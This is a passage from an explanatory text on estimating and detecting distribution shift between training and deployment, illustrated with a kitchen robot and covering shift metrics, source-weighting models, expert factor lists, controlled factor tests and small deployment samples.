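diversity shift = ½ ∫ |p(z) − q(z)| dz, over features that occur in only one setting

correlation shift = ½ ∫ √(p(z)q(z)) · Σ_y |p(y|z) − q(y|z)| dz, over features that occur in both

Both lie between 0 and 1. If half of the kitchens have white cabinets in both settings and the link between color and handle disappears in deployment, the correlation shift is 0.5. If the link reverses, it is 1.

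To estimate the measures for images, Ye and colleagues train a network to distinguish training images from deployment images, then compare how the network's internal features are distributed in the two sets.

| Dataset | Main difference between training and test | Diversity shift | Correlation shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | photographs, paintings, cartoons or sketches | 0.81 | 0.00 |
| Terra Incognita | location of the wildlife camera | 0.92 | 0.00 |
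| Colored digits | how color relates to the digit | 0.00 | 0.55 |
| CelebA | how gender relates to hair color | 0.02 | 0.29 |
| ImageNet-V2 | a new collection of similar photographs | 0.01 | 0.49 |

The last row is surprising because people can hardly tell ImageNet-V2 from the original ImageNet photographs, yet networks do worse on ImageNet-V2. Some of the 0.49 may be noise, since ImageNet-V2 has only about ten images per category. The estimates can be very imprecise. For tissue scans from different hospitals, the estimated diversity shift was 1.07, which is above the theoretical maximum, with an error of 0.80.

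Correlation shift can be zero even when the correlations are unstable. It is calculated from features that occur in both settings, and there are few of these when diversity shift is close to 1. The wildlife photographs could therefore contain misleading correlations that it does not detect.

Ye and colleagues also compared ordinary training with 15 methods designed for new environments. None beat ordinary training on both the datasets with mostly diversity shift and those with mostly correlation shift. Risk extrapolation and group DRO did slightly better overall on the correlation-shift datasets, but only because of their results on the colored digits, for which the researchers had chosen settings using data from the test environment. Knowing which kind of shift to expect may help a team choose a method, but measuring correlation shift requires labeled examples from deployment, which the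 team could also use to test its model.

Leibovich and colleagues needed only unlabeled images to improve their ranking of 60 grasping policies. For each policy, they recorded the activity in one layer of its network on training scenes and fitted a probability distribution to it. They then calculated how likely the network's response to real images was under that distribution. They rescaled this likelihood and the policy's score in simulation to run from 0 to 1 across all the policies, and multiplied the two:

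combined score = simulation score × likelihood of the real images

The score ranks a policy highly only if the policy does well in simulation and its network responds to real images much as it does to training images. The score does not predict how often any policy will succeed.

The method needed very little data. It ranked the policies similarly whether it used 704 images from 64 scripted grasps, 100 of those images, or just the first image from each grasp. Testing a single policy on the real robot, by contrast, took 60 to 75 minutes. The combined score also ranked the policies better in every comparison than an earlier method that had access to 2,940 real grasping attempts. The improvement in rank correlation over simulation scores alone depended on the choice of layer, averaging 38% with the earlier layers and 11% with the later ones.

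### Learning from how datasets shift together

A team with data from several sources could also ask which of them most resemble the place of deployment. *Out-of-distribution generalization under random, dense distributional shifts* (Jeong and Rothenhäusler, 2024) assumes that sources differ from deployment through many small, random changes. Its model divides the possible deployment cases into m groups of equal probability. One group might be narrow kitchens with knobs. For each source, the probability of each group is multiplied by a random positive weight, and the results are rescaled to sum to one. The weights of two sources can be correlated, as when two designers both build too many narrow kitchens.

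Let φ be anything measurable, such as the height of the counter or the time the robot takes. If m is large and each source supplies plenty of data, the model implies

Cov( average of φ in source i, average of φ in source j ) ≈ (Σ_ij / m) · Var(φ)

Here Σ_ij is the covariance between the random weights of sources i and j, and Var(φ) is the variance of φ in deployment. Because Σ_ij is the same for every φ, the team can estimate Σ_ij from quantities it can observe in deployment, such as counter heights, and apply the estimate to quantities it can't yet observe, such as the robot's times.

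Jeong and Rothenhäusler then train on a weighted mixture of the sources. If source k has weight β_k, the expected loss beyond the best achievable is proportional to

Σ_i Σ_j β_i β_j Σ_ij

so the best weights are those that make this sum smallest. If all k sources have variance 1 and every pair has correlation ρ, equal weights are best and the sum is ρ + (1−ρ)/k, the same expression that limited the effective number of environments. Unequal correlations call for unequal weights. Suppose designers A and B have a correlation of 0.9 because they copy each other, while C works independently. The best weights are about 26% each for A and B and 49% for C.

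In practice, Σ is unknown, so the method instead finds the weights for which the weighted sum of the sources' feature averages is closest to the deployment averages across many features. This is an ordinary linear regression, except that each row is a feature and each column is a source.

Jeong and Rothenhäusler tested the method, which gives each data source a single weight, on American census data. They used about 500 occupation categories to predict people's incomes in one state, training on data from California and then adding more and more data from Puerto Rico. With Texas as the target, the first Puerto Rican data reduced the error of every method. As they added more, the error stayed low for the single-weight method but began to rise for the two others, one of which weighted all records equally and the other weighted each record by how typical it was of Texas. With Washington State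 as the target, the single-weight method gave the Puerto Rican data a weight close to zero, while adding that data made the other two methods steadily worse.

In a second example, the sources were gene-activity data from four human tissues and the target was the brain's cortex. The estimated weights were 78% for the frontal cortex, 17% for the cerebellum and about 5% for two kinds of fat tissue combined. That ordering makes biological sense, but the example did not include a test of predictions.

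The random-shift model also puts a ceiling on the value of data from one source, like the 1/ρ ceiling for kitchens. Zhang and Rothenhäusler (2026), in *Summary-powered prediction under distribution shift*, write the variance of an average over n records from one source as approximately

(1/n + δ²) · Var(φ)

where δ² measures the strength of the random shift. However large n is, the records are worth fewer than 1/δ² records from the target. With δ² = 0.01, even a million records from one shop are worth fewer than 100 from the shop where the forecasts will apply.

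Zhang and Rothenhäusler compared daily sales of 50 items in ten shops. The differences between shops roughly followed a normal distribution, as the model predicts, but were larger than sampling error could explain. Their method takes a forecasting model trained on one shop and adjusts it using only summary figures from another, such as average demand for each item. The size of the adjustment depends on the estimated strength of the shift. The adjusted forecasts were more accurate than the originals, and nearly as accurate as when the researchers chose the size of the adjustment using the second shop's test data.

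### When the random-shift model fails

The random-shift model suits differences that come from many small causes, but it describes a single large change poorly. If a customer's kitchens match designer A's in every recorded feature but have the camera half a meter lower, the regression will put nearly all the weight on A and indicate a close match. The weights are also always positive, so the model gives every kind of deployment kitchen some probability in every source and cannot represent a kitchen that no source could have produced.

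*Augmented Inverse Hybrid Weighting* (2026) relaxes the assumption that all changes are random by allowing a systematic shift in chosen variables as well as a random one. *Beyond Reweighting* (2024) allows for unobserved variables that change how the outcome depends on the observed ones, but it models their shifts as random too. It therefore does not cover an unobserved variable that differs from its deployment value by the same amount in every source.

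The estimators all miss a factor that is constant in every source and leaves no trace in the recorded data. Suppose every drawer in every training kitchen runs smoothly and nobody recorded how drawers move. Every estimate could then show little unseen variation even if the robot fails in half of all homes because their drawers stick. Good–Turing and Chao2 have no types of drawer movement to count. OoD-Bench and Leibovich and colleagues' score compare images, and a sticking drawer looks normal in an image. The random-shift regression has no column or row in which the difference could appear.

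### Lists of factors

One remedy is to ask experts to list what might vary, then count how many values of each factor the training data contain, which makes a factor with only one value easy to spot. *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) organizes such a list for robots that handle objects into changes in what the robot sees, what the instruction means and how the robot has to move.

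The team could estimate how complete its list is by applying Chao2 to the experts' lists. Suppose six experts write lists separately, with 12 factors appearing on only one list and six on exactly two. The estimate is that at least (5/6) × 144/12 = 10 factors are on no list. This will be too low if the experts have similar backgrounds, since they will tend to forget the same things, much as Knight and Leveson's programmers made identical mistakes without talking to one another. Asking people with different experience, such as a carpenter or a repair technician, should help more than asking another roboticist.

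### Changing one factor at a time

A list of what could differ doesn't show which differences affect the robot's performance. The team can find out by changing one factor at a time in an otherwise familiar kitchen and checking whether performance drops. Nasiriany and colleagues used this method to discover that their model was sensitive to the camera's position. Gao, Belkhale and colleagues built a set of such tests for a real robot and found that current models that take both images and instructions still have trouble with several kinds of change in meaning.

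Changing factors one at a time takes far fewer tests than the crossed designs that combine them, but still many. Distinguishing a success rate of 80% from one of 60% takes about 80 trials per condition by the usual statistical standards, so checking 20 factors would take almost 1,700 trials. Separate tests can also miss failures, because a robot that can use either of two cues may pass when only one changes but fail when both do.

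These tests can include only factors that someone has thought of and can control. Factors are easier to control on a real robot than in simulation. The team can make a real drawer stick by wedging a strip of rubber beside it, even if the team's simulator can't represent sticking.

### Small samples from deployment

Trying the robot in a few real homes can reveal a problem that nobody has identified. If sticking drawers make it fail in half of all homes, the chance of seeing no such failure in five randomly chosen homes is 3%. The constant error in the earlier example, where simulated kitchens raised the robot's scores by 8 points, would also be easy to detect. If scores vary between homes with a standard deviation of 10 points, the average over 30 homes has a standard error of 1.8 points.

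Small samples are therefore good at finding errors that affect every training source and many deployment sites, which are the errors the other estimates miss most completely. They are much less useful for rare problems. Thirty random homes have a 96% chance of including at least one with a feature found in 10% of homes, but only a 26% chance for a feature found in 1%. The team still needs expert lists and deliberate tests to find rare problems.

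The visits must be representative of future customers' homes and the conditions in them. Thirty visits during a dry summer share the same weather, so none would reveal drawers that stick only when it is damp. Spreading the same thirty visits over a year would give the team a chance to find those drawers.
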